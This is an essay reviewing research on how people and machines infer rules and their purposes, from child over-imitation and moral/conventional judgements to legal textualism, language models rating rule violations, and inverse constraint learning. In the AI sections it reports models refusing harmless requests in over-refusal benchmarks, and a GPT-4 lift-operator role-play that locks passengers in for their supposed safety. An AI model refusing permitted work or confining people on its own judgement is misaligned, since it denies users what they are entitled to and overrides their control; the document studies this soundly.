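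Children behave differently when they already know a quicker way. In *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children* (McGuigan and Robertson, 2015), children at first used the efficient method and ignored another child's useless actions. They began copying those actions after seeing several more children perform them, but went back to the efficient method when they had a last turn in private. Anan would do the same, since she obeys a norm only because she fears what others will do. Schleihauf, Mombaur and Pauen (2020) showed 107 children aged five and six an inefficient method, then an efficient one, then the inefficient one again, and the children copied each method after seeing it. It made no difference whether the demonstrator was a person or a robot. The children knew the inefficient method was slower when they returned to it, so a false belief about the box can't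 explain why they did. But their earlier willingness to drop that method doesn't look like commitment to a norm.

Schleihauf and Hoehl have proposed that children copy adults through two processes. When an adult operates a container in what looks like an ordinary way, such as pressing a button, children copy quickly without thinking about why. When an action obviously can't have an effect, or when children learn there is another way, they stop to consider, and then it matters whether they like the person or think the action is a norm. On this account, Lyons and colleagues mostly observed the first process, and the researchers who used puppets mostly observed the second.

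Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this account on 61 children of about five. Another 28 saw no demonstration. The children watched one adult tear up somebody's picture and another comfort the victim. One of these adults then took a marble from a transparent box, adding four useless steps, and later the other showed the efficient way. If the first round of copying is unthinking, children should copy the picture-tearer as much as the helper. In the second round, after seeing the efficient way, they should drop the useless steps more readily if the picture-tearer had shown them.

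The two groups didn't differ significantly in the first round. After the children had seen the efficient way, the estimated chance that they would copy any given step fell from 43.6 to 17.7 per cent. It fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the main prediction about the second round failed. The researchers point out that children who had first watched the helper still performed more useless steps than children who had seen no demonstration, while those who had first watched the picture-tearer didn't. This is weak support, because the helper's group didn't differ significantly from the picture-tearer's group and had copied slightly more to begin with.

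Results like these also depend heavily on which steps the adult demonstrates. The estimated chance of copying was 55.8 per cent for steps that touched the box and 9.6 per cent for steps that didn't, such as clapping. But half of the children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever on top of the box, compared with 57 per cent of those who had just watched an adult push it. Pushing the lever is therefore almost no evidence of imitation. Pressing the button on the side is much better evidence, because 74 per cent of children did it after a demonstration and only 11 per cent without one.

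Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, estimated that about 60 per cent of studies had used the same puzzle box as Horner and Whiten, in which the adult performs both the useful and the useless actions with a single stick. They gave French and Serbian schoolchildren aged five to twelve a different task, fishing a small bucket out of a jar. Those who couldn't do it watched an adult circle the jar with a piece of string and then bend a pipe cleaner into a hook. Only a third copied the useless step with the string. High rates of over-imitation may therefore be partly due to that puzzle box.

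Few researchers now defend a single explanation of over-imitation. There is still evidence for a causal one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* links over-imitation to earlier failure at a task, when a child has most reason to think she is missing something. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes children as selective imitators who adjust to whether they are learning a skill or a convention. The most useful finding for the newcomer is that a learner can start with a vague belief that a step matters and decide later, from what she sees next, whether it reflects a fact or a norm.

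### Whether the act would be all right without the rule

Experiments with puppets can show that a child thinks there is a right way to do something. To find out what kind of rule she takes it to be, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children to imagine that the rule didn't exist. Turiel reported in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) that children typically say hitting someone would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it or the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school had no rule about it. He called the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional. Kenward and Östh report that children can distinguish violations of the two from about age three.

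In the river example, the question would be whether people could use the bridge if the village had no rule against it. A villager who sees the rule as a convention would say yes. One who thinks crossing endangers a pedlar would say no. So would one who thinks she would fall through the planks herself, since they are rotten with or without a rule. The question therefore distinguishes conventions from everything else, but it doesn't distinguish moral rules from plain dangers.

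In *Children's Conceptions of Moral and Prudential Rules*, Tisak and Turiel (1984) interviewed children between about six and ten about moral and prudential rules. A prudential rule, such as one against running on ice, protects only the person who follows it. The children understood that both kinds of rule prevent real harm, but they thought it worse to break a moral rule and connected moral rules with how people treat each other. Prudential rules are the closest thing in this research to factual restrictions. To identify one, an interviewer has to ask who would get hurt, not just what would happen without the rule.

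Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) objected that research in Turiel's tradition had relied on playground harms. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, they gave adults less familiar cases in an online survey. In one, an officer on a cargo ship whips a sailor who got drunk on watch. About 50 per cent said this was all right 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and common, but no more than about 10 per cent said so when it happened on a modern American ship. In another, instructors physically abuse elite soldiers during training to prepare them for interrogation. More than half accepted this when the military authorities allowed it, but only about one in ten did when the authorities had banned it. Many people's verdicts changed with the custom or the authority even though the harm was the same, which on Turiel's view should happen only with conventions.

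Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) replied in *The Morality of Harm* after repeating part of the survey and asking people to explain their answers. Those who thought that the victim suffered an injustice, or that someone had violated his rights, mostly condemned the act whatever the authorities said. This saves the distinction by limiting the moral pattern to unjust harm rather than harm in general. It also makes the distinction harder to use, because an observer who wants to predict whether people will still condemn an act after the rule against it is repealed must first find out whether they consider the act unjust, and knowing who gets hurt isn't enough to settle that. Some respondents who excused the whipping set 300 years ago may also have meant only that the officer didn't know any better.

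Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said these acts would be wrong even in a country where they were customary. So people can believe that no authority could lift an act norm, even when the norm has nothing to do with harm. If the villagers had dedicated their bridge to the drowned, they might give the same answers that Turiel expected about hitting.

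### Who has to keep the rule

A learner who decides that a restriction is a norm still needs to know whom it applies to and where. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that, on the normative view of over-imitation, children expect everyone to perform the useless step, not just themselves and the adult they watched. But Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children performed the step less often when the context differed from that of the demonstration. If children had taken the step to be a fact about the apparatus, the change of context shouldn't have mattered.

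In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012), three-year-olds protested about harmful acts whoever committed them, but protested about breaches of a game's rules only when the player belonged to their own group. A child who behaved like this at the river might scold a neighbour for using the bridge but say nothing to a pedlar from another valley. An observer who watched only pedlars could wrongly conclude that there was no rule.

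*Young Children Use Pedagogical Cues* (Butler et al., 2015) found that three-year-olds protested when others didn't follow an adult's action, whether she had deliberately taught it or they had merely seen her do it, but teaching strengthened the effect. The paper also cites earlier work in which children protested after watching a knowledgeable person use an object, without any teaching or words like "should". The villagers never taught the newcomer to avoid the bridge. If adults learn in the same way, she might still feel that a neighbour who crossed it was doing something wrong, with no better grounds than the children had.

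Adults also consider how many people agree. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational Learners and Metaethics*, found that people were more inclined to think a moral claim holds for everyone when they learned that nearly everyone accepts it. When opinion was divided, they were more inclined to think the answer depends on one's culture. This is a sensible way to infer how widely a norm applies, but a common danger would also produce wide agreement, even without a universal norm. For example, people everywhere keep their hands off hot stoves to avoid being burned.

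### Whether the rule forbids an act or a result

Learners also have to work out what a rule forbids. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that they do so by statistical reasoning based on the *size principle*, which psychologists first used to explain how children learn words. If two rules both fit the examples a learner has seen, she should favour the one that covers fewer cases, because the examples would be a bigger coincidence if the wider rule were true. A child reasons in the same way when she hears "dog" applied to three dogs and never to a cat, and concludes that it doesn't mean "animal".

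Suppose the newcomer has heard villagers scold people at the old bridge. She is sure there is a norm but unsure which one. It may be the act norm against walking on the bridge, or the outcome norm against endangering anyone on it. She can think of six kinds of conduct that would endanger someone on the bridge: walking on it with a load, walking on it without one, shaking the handrail, kicking out a plank, driving a goat across, and throwing stones at the supports. The act norm covers only the first two, while the outcome norm covers all six.

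If each scolding is equally likely to be for any kind of conduct the norm forbids, the probability that a scolding is for walking is 1 under the act norm and 1/3 under the outcome norm. Three scoldings in a row for walking therefore have a probability of 1 under the act norm and (1/3)³ = 1/27 under the outcome norm. If the newcomer began by thinking the two norms equally likely, she should now believe in the act norm with probability 27/28, or about 0.96. Even if she had begun by thinking the outcome norm nine times as likely, she should now think the act norm three times as likely. But a single scolding for shaking the handrail would rule out the act norm.

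Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. They gave adults a few examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked what else the rule forbade. When every example showed someone causing a bad result, people tended to conclude that the rule didn't forbid letting such a result stand. When some examples showed someone letting it stand, they inferred a wider rule. The researchers also looked at recorded conversations between parents and young children, and found that parents mostly objected to things the child had done. A child who followed the size principle would learn from this that rules are usually about actions. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, found that adults lean towards act-based rules when the examples leave the matter open, and argued that this preference could come from experience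 with earlier rules.

One objection is that the examples learners see are rarely a random sample. People may scold walkers more often because more people walk on bridges than throw stones at bridges. If nine out of ten breaches of the outcome norm were cases of walking, three scoldings for walking would have a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, under that norm. The act norm's probability would then rise only from 0.5 to 0.58. Parents' complaints have the same problem, since parents notice a child who spills milk much more easily than one who fails to stop her brother from spilling it. A learner who doesn't allow for this will infer too many act norms.

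Critics who think people are born with much of their moral knowledge object to a different part of the account. John Mikhail, for example, argues in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) that children draw distinctions too subtle for them to have learned from what adults tell them. A learner can use statistics to choose between rules only if she has already thought of them, and to choose between a rule about acts and a rule about results, she must be able to distinguish doing something from letting it happen. Nichols can accept that this ability may be innate and still hold that experience determines which rules children end up with. The experiments with adults can't settle the matter, because adults have had decades to learn what rules are usually like.

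The size principle is also of little help if the newcomer only sees people taking the ford, since nobody has then broken a rule in front of her. When villagers do shout at someone on the bridge, she needs to know whether they are scolding him or warning him. If they shout only because the planks might give way under him, they will shout only at walkers, just as they would under the act norm. Suppose she starts by giving equal probabilities to the act norm, the outcome norm and a danger to the walker. If each forbidden kind of conduct is equally likely to attract a scolding, as originally assumed, three shouts at walkers reduce the probability of the outcome norm to about 2 per cent and raise the other two to 49 per cent each.

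## Whether a rule still binds when its purpose is absent

The newcomer at the river has to guess both what the villagers' rule is and why they have it. Legal psychologists make the problem easier by telling people both the rule and the reason for it. They then describe someone who does what the rule's wording forbids without causing the harm it exists to prevent, and ask whether that person broke the rule. Anyone who thinks a restriction stops applying when its reason is absent should answer no.

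### New shoes on a clean floor

John wants to keep his flat clean, so he hangs a sign on the front door that forbids shoes inside. A guest in dirty boots breaks both the wording and the purpose of his rule, and a guest with clean bare feet breaks neither. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but leaves the floor clean, while a guest with muddy bare feet obeys the wording but dirties the floor. Wearing the new shoes is like crossing the oak bridge, because the act is forbidden but the harm the rule is meant to prevent is absent.

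In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) gave 200 volunteers cases of all four kinds, using this rule and three others about vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. They asked whether the person in each case had violated the rule. In *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people the same question about eight rules, with each person making 96 quick decisions. The percentages below are averages over all the rules in each experiment.

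| Guest | Wording | Purpose | Said "violated" (Struchiner and colleagues) | Said "violated" (Engelmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Broken | Defeated | 93% | 95% |
| Brand-new shoes | Broken | Intact | 62% | 65% |
| Muddy bare feet | Obeyed | Defeated | 22% | 26% |
| Clean bare feet | Obeyed | Intact | 4% | 4% |

Both wording and purpose affect whether people think a rule has been violated, but wording matters more. In the earlier experiment, the odds that people would see a violation were 5.6 times as high when someone broke only the wording as when someone defeated only the purpose. About half of the volunteers had studied law, and they followed the same pattern, with 58 per cent seeing a violation in the first case and 25 per cent in the second. In the terms used for the river, most people treated these rules as act norms, but almost four in ten did not count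 the new shoes as a violation.

People also hesitated over the new shoes. The median decision took 3.0 seconds when the person had violated only the rule's wording, compared with 2.3 seconds when the person had violated both wording and purpose or neither. Engelmann and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for "yes" or "no" builds up until it reaches a threshold. The evidence built up about a quarter as fast for the new shoes as for the dirty boots. Many of those who decided by the wording had therefore probably noticed that the purpose was missing.

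An earlier experiment by Struchiner and colleagues suggests that people are lenient for other reasons besides a rule's missing purpose. The researchers told 272 volunteers about the restaurant owner from Schauer's example, who bans dogs because one had annoyed the customers. Ninety per cent said that a woman broke the rule by bringing in a bag holding a silent dog that looked like a toy, but only 48 per cent said the same about a guide dog. The volunteers rated both animals as clearly dogs and as equally unlikely to bother anyone, so the verdicts should have been similar if people had considered only the rule's purpose. Many people probably excused the guide dog because they thought it would be unfair to turn its owner away.

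Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, tested this more directly by giving some rules bad purposes. In one story, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h. Some of the 127 law students read that he wanted safer roads, and others that he wanted to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. When the purpose was good, students' agreement that someone had violated the rule was about 2 points higher on a seven-point scale if the person's act defeated that purpose. When the purpose was bad, agreement was only 0.35 points higher, which could easily have been chance. The students' own disapproval of the act statistically accounted for the gap between these two effects, so they weren't simply working out what the rule-maker wanted.

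Villagers may therefore disagree about whether the bridge rule still applies even if they agree about why their ancestors made it. Those who find crossing disrespectful will be more inclined than those who see no harm in it to say that the rule covers the new planks, whatever their ancestors had in mind.

People also judge violations differently when they have less time. In another experiment, Flanagan and colleagues made some people answer within four seconds and others wait 15 seconds. Defeating the rule's purpose raised the share of "violated" answers by about 39 percentage points among those who had to hurry and 24 points among those who had to wait. Breaking its wording raised the share by about 48 and 66 points, respectively. A villager who shouts at once may be reacting to the danger she sees, while a council that meets the next day may care more about the rule's wording.

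### Fifteen countries and a coordination game

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment in 15 countries and further studies, with 5,794 participants in all. Across the countries, people tended to rely on a rule's wording more than its purpose. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others, because moral judgements of the act influenced verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts relied on the wording more than other people did.

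Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) gives the example of a law, meant to prevent accidents, that punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. A driver who has rinsed his mouth with an alcoholic mouthwash breaks only the wording of the law, while one who has taken ecstasy complies with the wording but defeats its purpose.

The team also investigated why wording matters so much. In a game, they rewarded pairs of players who couldn't communicate for reaching the same verdict, and this strengthened the players' preference for the literal reading. The players might have disagreed about whether the mouthwash driver deserved punishment, but each could expect the other to know what the law's words covered. Hannikainen suggests that people with different moral views can easily agree on a rule's literal meaning.

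If that is right, people have a reason to stick to a rule's wording that doesn't depend on its original purpose. A villager may not know what her neighbours think of the carpenters' work, but she can be confident that they all know which structure is the bridge. However, the game rewarded players for agreeing on verdicts and didn't require them to take a detour such as wading through the river. Its results help explain why a group would keep calling the crossing a violation, but they are weaker evidence that people would keep accepting the detour.

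### Broken, but not wrong

Children clearly distinguish breaking a rule from deserving blame. For her dissertation, *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, Bregant (2018) told 76 children aged four to ten about a school library. The teachers let each child take home only four books, because more won't fit into a backpack and children then lose them or get them dirty. Anyone who takes more has to stay inside at recess. Timmy takes six, two of them for a friend who is home sick. In one version, he has brought an extra-large backpack that holds all six.

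All 39 children who heard about the ordinary backpack said that Timmy had broken the rule and should miss recess. Of the 37 who heard about the large one, 34 said that he had broken the rule, but only one wanted him to miss recess, even though the teachers had announced that penalty as part of the rule. These children also mostly denied that he had done anything wrong or that the teachers would be angry. Average disapproval, on a scale from 0 to 3 that combined these answers, was 2.62 for the ordinary backpack and 0.34 for the large one.

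A few children thought Timmy hadn't broken the rule, but the 55 who were sure he had were also lenient about the large backpack. Their average disapproval was 2.57 with the ordinary backpack and 0.24 with the large one. His kindness to a sick friend doesn't explain the difference, since he was equally kind in both stories. The children might have assumed that the books got dirty only when the backpack was too small, so Bregant ran another study in which the books came back undamaged in both versions. She reports that the children's leniency didn't depend on such assumptions. Older children were harsher than younger ones about the ordinary backpack and more forgiving about the large one.

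People often say that someone broke a rule but see no reason to blame him. This apparent conflict comes partly from how researchers ask the question. Struchiner and colleagues gave 364 people cases in which someone either broke only the wording of a rule or defeated only its purpose. When they asked just whether the person had broken the rule, or added only a question about its wording, the two kinds of case received almost the same average rating on a seven-point scale (3.46 and 3.54). When they also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the average rating for breaking only the wording rose to 4.58, while the other barely changed.

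It seems that people who have no other way to clear someone of blame may do so by denying that he broke the rule. Once they can say separately that he did nothing blameworthy, they are more willing to admit the breach. Bregant asked about punishment before she asked whether Timmy had broken the rule. The children had therefore already let him off, which may be one reason why 92 per cent of them called the harmless act a breach, compared with 62 per cent of the adults. (The stories and the ages were different too, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

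Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People's idea of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose, with the situation determining which counts for more. Or people may think of a rule as only its wording, but hesitate to say "he broke it" because that sounds like an accusation. The data fit both explanations. If the second is right, the 38 per cent who let the new shoes pass may have thought that the rule still applied but that the guest deserved no reproach.

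### Which answer bears on lapse

Whether someone broke a rule, whether the act was wrong, and whether the rule should be kept are separate questions. Someone can consistently say that Timmy broke the rule, that he did nothing wrong, and that the library should keep its limit because most children have ordinary backpacks. Legal philosophers who follow Hart can accept all three claims, since they distinguish what a rule requires from whether anyone ought to obey or enforce it.

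If people say that an act broke a rule, they think the rule is in force and covers the act. This is evidence against automatic lapse, because they apply the rule even where its purpose is absent. But their answer doesn't show that the rule still gives anyone much reason to comply. If the villagers resembled the children in Bregant's study, they would tell the newcomer that she had broken the rule of the bridge but wouldn't hold it against her.

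The question about wrongness is more useful to someone deciding what to do. If people agree that she broke the rule but see nothing wrong in it, the restriction hardly binds in that case. The newcomer's conclusion may also depend on which reaction she observes. She will infer an act norm if she listens to how the villagers describe the crossing, but an outcome norm if she watches only whom they punish. Both norms may correctly describe what the villagers do.

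Neither Timmy's backpack nor the new shoes can settle whether people should keep or repeal the rule, because in both stories the rule's purpose is missing from one case but still matters in others. The next guest may arrive in dirty boots, and the next child with a small backpack. At the river, by contrast, the carpenters removed the danger for everyone. To match the river case more closely, we could say that John has replaced his carpet with a floor that no shoe can dirty, then ask whether a guest who keeps her shoes on does anything wrong and whether John should take down the sign.

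People would probably be more lenient if no shoe could do any damage than if a single guest had new shoes. John has some reason to be strict with a guest in new shoes, because he would otherwise have to inspect everyone's soles at the door. He would not have that reason if all shoes were harmless. This prediction could fail if his friends had come to think of bare feet as a sign of respect for the host.

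These results are also hard to apply to learned restrictions because the participants had read the rule and knew its purpose. The newcomer has only seen people take the ford, so she has no wording to compare with a purpose. We therefore cannot use the 62 per cent who judged the new shoes a violation to estimate how many villagers would object to her crossing. The experiments do show that people who know exactly why a rule exists can still treat it as covering harmless cases.

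### Language models given the same cases

Companies increasingly give language models, the programs behind chatbots, rules written in ordinary language, so researchers have tested whether the models apply such rules the way people do. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) report five experiments with 13 models in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. The first version, from 2025, had only two of the experiments and four of the models.

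The original stories are on the internet, so a model might repeat human answers from its training data. To guard against this, Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions of stories about dogs, vehicles, shoes and hunting after the first four models had finished training. For example, the animal that disturbs a restaurant without being a dog changed from a naughty monkey to a squawking parrot. They gave old or new stories to 115 people and to 240 separate runs of each model.

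Wording and purpose both affected every model's verdicts, in the new stories as well as the old. People relied slightly less on the wording in the new stories. Breaking a rule's wording raised their ratings by 2.78 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.08 in the old stories. All four models shifted in the same direction, though nobody had predicted this shift. That is hard to explain if the models were only repeating old answers.

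In a second experiment with four newer and smaller models, Nunes and colleagues compared average ratings for 32 kinds of case. Under various instructions and answer scales, the correlations between models and people were at least 0.78, with a median of 0.91. But a model could correlate highly with people even if it ignored purpose completely. If it counted only breaches of the wording, and all of them, as violations, its answers to the four kinds of case would be 100, 100, 0 and 0 per cent. Those answers have a correlation of 0.93 with the 93, 62, 22 and 4 per cent that Struchiner and colleagues found among people. The separate effect of purpose on the models' ratings is better evidence that they take account of it.

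The models differed from people in how much their answers varied. Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's randomness setting to match the human spread of answers as closely as possible. Even so, the standard deviation of ratings for a given case averaged 1.16 among people, but only about 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. If a model gives nearly the same verdict every time, someone who asks it about the new shoes might never learn that people disagree and that more than a third would allow them.

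Instructions about response time also affected the models differently. Nunes and colleagues told the models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for 15, although neither instruction changed how long the programs ran. The choice of instruction did not change how much weight GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave to wording and purpose. When told to reflect, Gemini 1.5 Pro called 70 per cent of the harmless breaches violations, up from 54 per cent, and Claude 3 Opus went from 89 to 98 per cent. People also become more likely to call these breaches violations when they have to wait before answering.

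Reflection leads people to give more weight to a rule's wording. When Nunes and colleagues varied how much reasoning newer models did before answering, most of the models showed no detectable change, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to the rule's purpose at higher settings. So a model can match average human verdicts and still differ from people in how more reasoning affects its answers.

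### Narrow and broad readings of a model's own rules

In these experiments, the models judged other people's behaviour under rules with a stated purpose. The principles developers use to train models are often vaguer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revisions. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", a model might count only physical injury as harm, or it might include hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and it may switch between these readings without warning.

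Their most vivid example is a conversation in which GPT-4 plays the operator of a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. A passenger tells the model that a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown. When a couple then ask to go to the lobby, the model locks them in the lift for their own safety. After hearing that some time has passed, it releases them because it now judges that keeping them there would do more harm than good. Under a narrower reading of the same law, it would have let them out at once.

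He and colleagues compare this method with a legal system and find several things missing. A court can look up what legislators said about the reason for a statute, but the list of principles has no such record. The method also doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies to the situation. Without that check, a model may criticise an answer under a principle that is in force but irrelevant to the case. The newcomer would make the same mistake if she applied the rule about endangering others to an empty oak bridge.

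They tried two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, and the other was to tell the models how to interpret them, much as judges follow legal traditions that favour a statute's wording or its purpose. With either remedy, a panel of models agreed significantly more often about whether a response complied with a rule. Agreement makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, but the panel could also agree to apply a rule where its purpose is absent, such as by turning away every guest in new shoes.

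### Refusing harmless requests

Models already make a mistake of this kind when they refuse requests that only sound dangerous. Developers train them to decline certain requests to prevent harm. An early test called XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. The word "kill" makes the question resemble requests that a model should refuse, but nobody would get hurt, so the rule's purpose is absent, as it is with the new shoes.

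Later tests are much larger. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui, Chiang and colleagues used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. They added 600 harmful requests, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. *FalseReject* (2025), by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, found that 29 leading models still refused requests unnecessarily, and that further training on suitable examples substantially reduced these refusals.

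The link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones suggests that many models differed mainly in how suspicious a request had to sound before they refused it. A model that was good at telling whether a request conflicted with a restriction's purpose could refuse most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

A refusal alone doesn't show why the restriction has spread to a harmless case. The model may have misjudged the request as dangerous, like a villager who hadn't heard about the new planks. Or it may have recognised that the request was harmless and refused anyway, because training had attached refusal to certain words or topics. Researchers could ask the model separately how likely the request is to cause harm. If it rates the risk as negligible and still refuses, the refusal works like an act norm. If it rates the risk as high, better information might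 be enough to change its behaviour. But the model's answer may not reflect what caused the refusal, so researchers would also need to test whether that information changes its response.

These tests, like the one with new shoes, mostly concern harmless exceptions to a restriction that still has a purpose. A restriction that had outlived its purpose would be, for example, a refusal to explain a software flaw after every copy of the software had been repaired or deleted. A model trained before the repairs would have learned the restriction while the danger was real, and could not have learned from that training when to stop applying it.

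## What constraint-learning algorithms recover and what transfers

Robots that learn by watching people face a version of the newcomer's problem. Engineers often can't write down every limit a robot should respect, because the right limit depends on the circumstances. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a car merging onto a motorway can leave a small gap in slow, dense traffic but should leave a larger one at high speed or in bad weather. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring such limits from people who already respect them, so that a program can apply them in new places. The inferred limits carry over well only if the program has learned what the demonstrators were trying to avoid, and not just where they didn't go.

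### Inferring a constraint from a missed opportunity

The method assumes that people who pass up an easy gain have a reason. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. In a simulator, the lower bridge is the quickest way to a goal, but in the real world a lion is standing on it, so an expert takes the upper one. A program trained only in the simulator has no information about the lion, but from the expert's behavior it can infer that it should stay off the lower bridge "for some unknown reason". This saves it from the lion, but because it never learned the reason, it would go on avoiding the bridge after the lion had left.

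To detect a missed opportunity, the program needs the reward for each course of action. Researchers usually supply these rewards, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. The program then finds the most rewarding plan that its current constraints permit. If the demonstrators don't follow that plan, the program forbids some part of it that they never carry out and searches again.

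Suppose the villagers have four ways across the river. The old bridge takes 1 unit of effort, a fallen tree takes 2, the usual ford takes 3, and another ford far upstream takes 5. In the program's data, they cross only at the usual ford. If the probability of each permitted route is proportional to exp(−effort), the search goes as follows.

| Round | Routes the program permits | Its best plan | Probability of the usual ford |
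|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | Bridge | 0.09 |
| 2 | Tree and both fords | Fallen tree | 0.26 |
| 3 | Both fords | Usual ford | 0.88 |

In the third round, the program's plan matches what the villagers do, so the program stops. Scobee and Sastry's version of the search adds whichever constraint makes the demonstrations most probable. It would forbid the bridge before the tree, because forbidding the tree first would raise the probability of the usual ford to only 0.12.

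Forbidding the distant ford as well would raise the probability from 0.88 to 1. But the program must also keep its list of constraints short, since otherwise it could explain any behaviour by forbidding everything else. It therefore doesn't add the distant ford to the list. The villagers have little reason to go there anyway, so their absence is weak evidence of a rule.

A list of forbidden routes is impractical for a robot that can move in countless different ways. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that estimates whether each action is permitted in each state. Their method trains a new policy under the network's current estimates, compares the policy's behavior with the demonstrations, and adjusts the network.

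The method can easily treat a preference as a constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it to build a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous commands, by comparing an expert's behaviour with that of a standard controller. According to the paper, if the expert leaves the controller's route where it was safe, the filter learns to avoid those safe states too. If the villagers took the ford because they liked the shade, the filter would still forbid the bridge.

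What counts as a missed opportunity also depends on where the program predicts each action will lead. Many versions learn this by experiment, which can be dangerous. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead estimate the dynamics from safe demonstrations. Their program uses the estimate to generate nearby behaviour that would have brought more reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids. Errors in the estimated dynamics can distort the inferred constraint, and Zhang and colleagues analyse by how much. At the river, a learner who wrongly believed that the bridge stopped halfway across would see no advantage in it, so she wouldn't infer a constraint from the villagers' detour.

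### Crashing and being unable to avoid a crash

Even a program that is given the reward and the dynamics may not recover the limit the demonstrators had in mind. Qadri and colleagues showed this with the example of a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means the car has hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also contains the states in which the car is still intact but the driver can no longer prevent a crash.

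Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree at 10 metres per second, with no room to steer around it. If its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 10 metres to stop. When it is 8 metres from the tree, it is outside the failure set but inside the tube. (The full definition also allows for disturbances such as wind, and puts a state in the tube if the worst disturbance could force a crash.)

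Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma that the rules "don't hit a tree" and "don't enter the tube" permit exactly the same ways of driving. Entering the tube always leads to a crash, and the tube includes every state in which the car has crashed, so a driver who avoids either one avoids both. Whatever is best under one rule is therefore best under the other, and someone who sees only safe driving can't tell which rule the driver has in mind.

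They then prove that, under idealised conditions, the algorithm recovers the tube. In the first round, the program has no constraints and drives randomly enough to sometimes reach every state, including crashes. Each state's score is the logarithm of how often the program visits it divided by how often the demonstrator does. A state that the program visits twice as often as the demonstrator scores about 0.69. A state that the demonstrator never visits gets an infinite score, which marks it as forbidden. If the demonstrator occasionally visits every state outside the tube, the forbidden states are exactly those in the tube.

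That last condition is hard to meet, because real drivers don't visit many safe places. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many different journeys cover more of the safe states, as long as the dynamics and the constraint are the same on every journey. The theorem also assumes that the program solves each step perfectly, and it applies only to constraints on states. A program limited to such constraints would record an act norm against walking on a bridge and the danger of rotten planks in the same way, as a ban on being on the bridge.

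To see what happens when the conditions don't hold perfectly, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car steering past a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Without driver input, the car moved forward at a speed of 0.6. The driver of an agile version could raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For a clumsy version, both limits were 0.7. Disturbances could push either car sideways or lengthways at up to 0.6. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away. The clumsy car could reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance could push it into the obstacle.

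The researchers trained expert drivers that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and destinations. The learning program had only the demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers computed the true tubes with a standard numerical method.

The obstacle was the same for both cars, but the clumsy car had a larger tube. The forbidden region the program inferred for each car resembled that car's tube, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. Each region therefore combined the obstacle's position with facts about the car, and the program could not separate the two.

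### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

Suppose we take the constraint from the car that needs 10 metres to stop and install it in one whose brakes are twice as strong. The second car could stop within 5 metres, but the constraint forces it to start braking at 10. Qadri and colleagues show that constraints from less agile vehicles generally make more agile ones too cautious. Sometimes the new vehicle may have no permitted route to its goal.

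Transferring a constraint from an agile vehicle to a clumsy one causes less trouble. An extremely agile vehicle can turn or stop almost instantly, so its tube is nearly identical to the failure set. A clumsy car given this constraint can use its own dynamics to work out how early to brake. But it has to plan ahead, because it would start braking too late if it only checked whether its present state was permitted.

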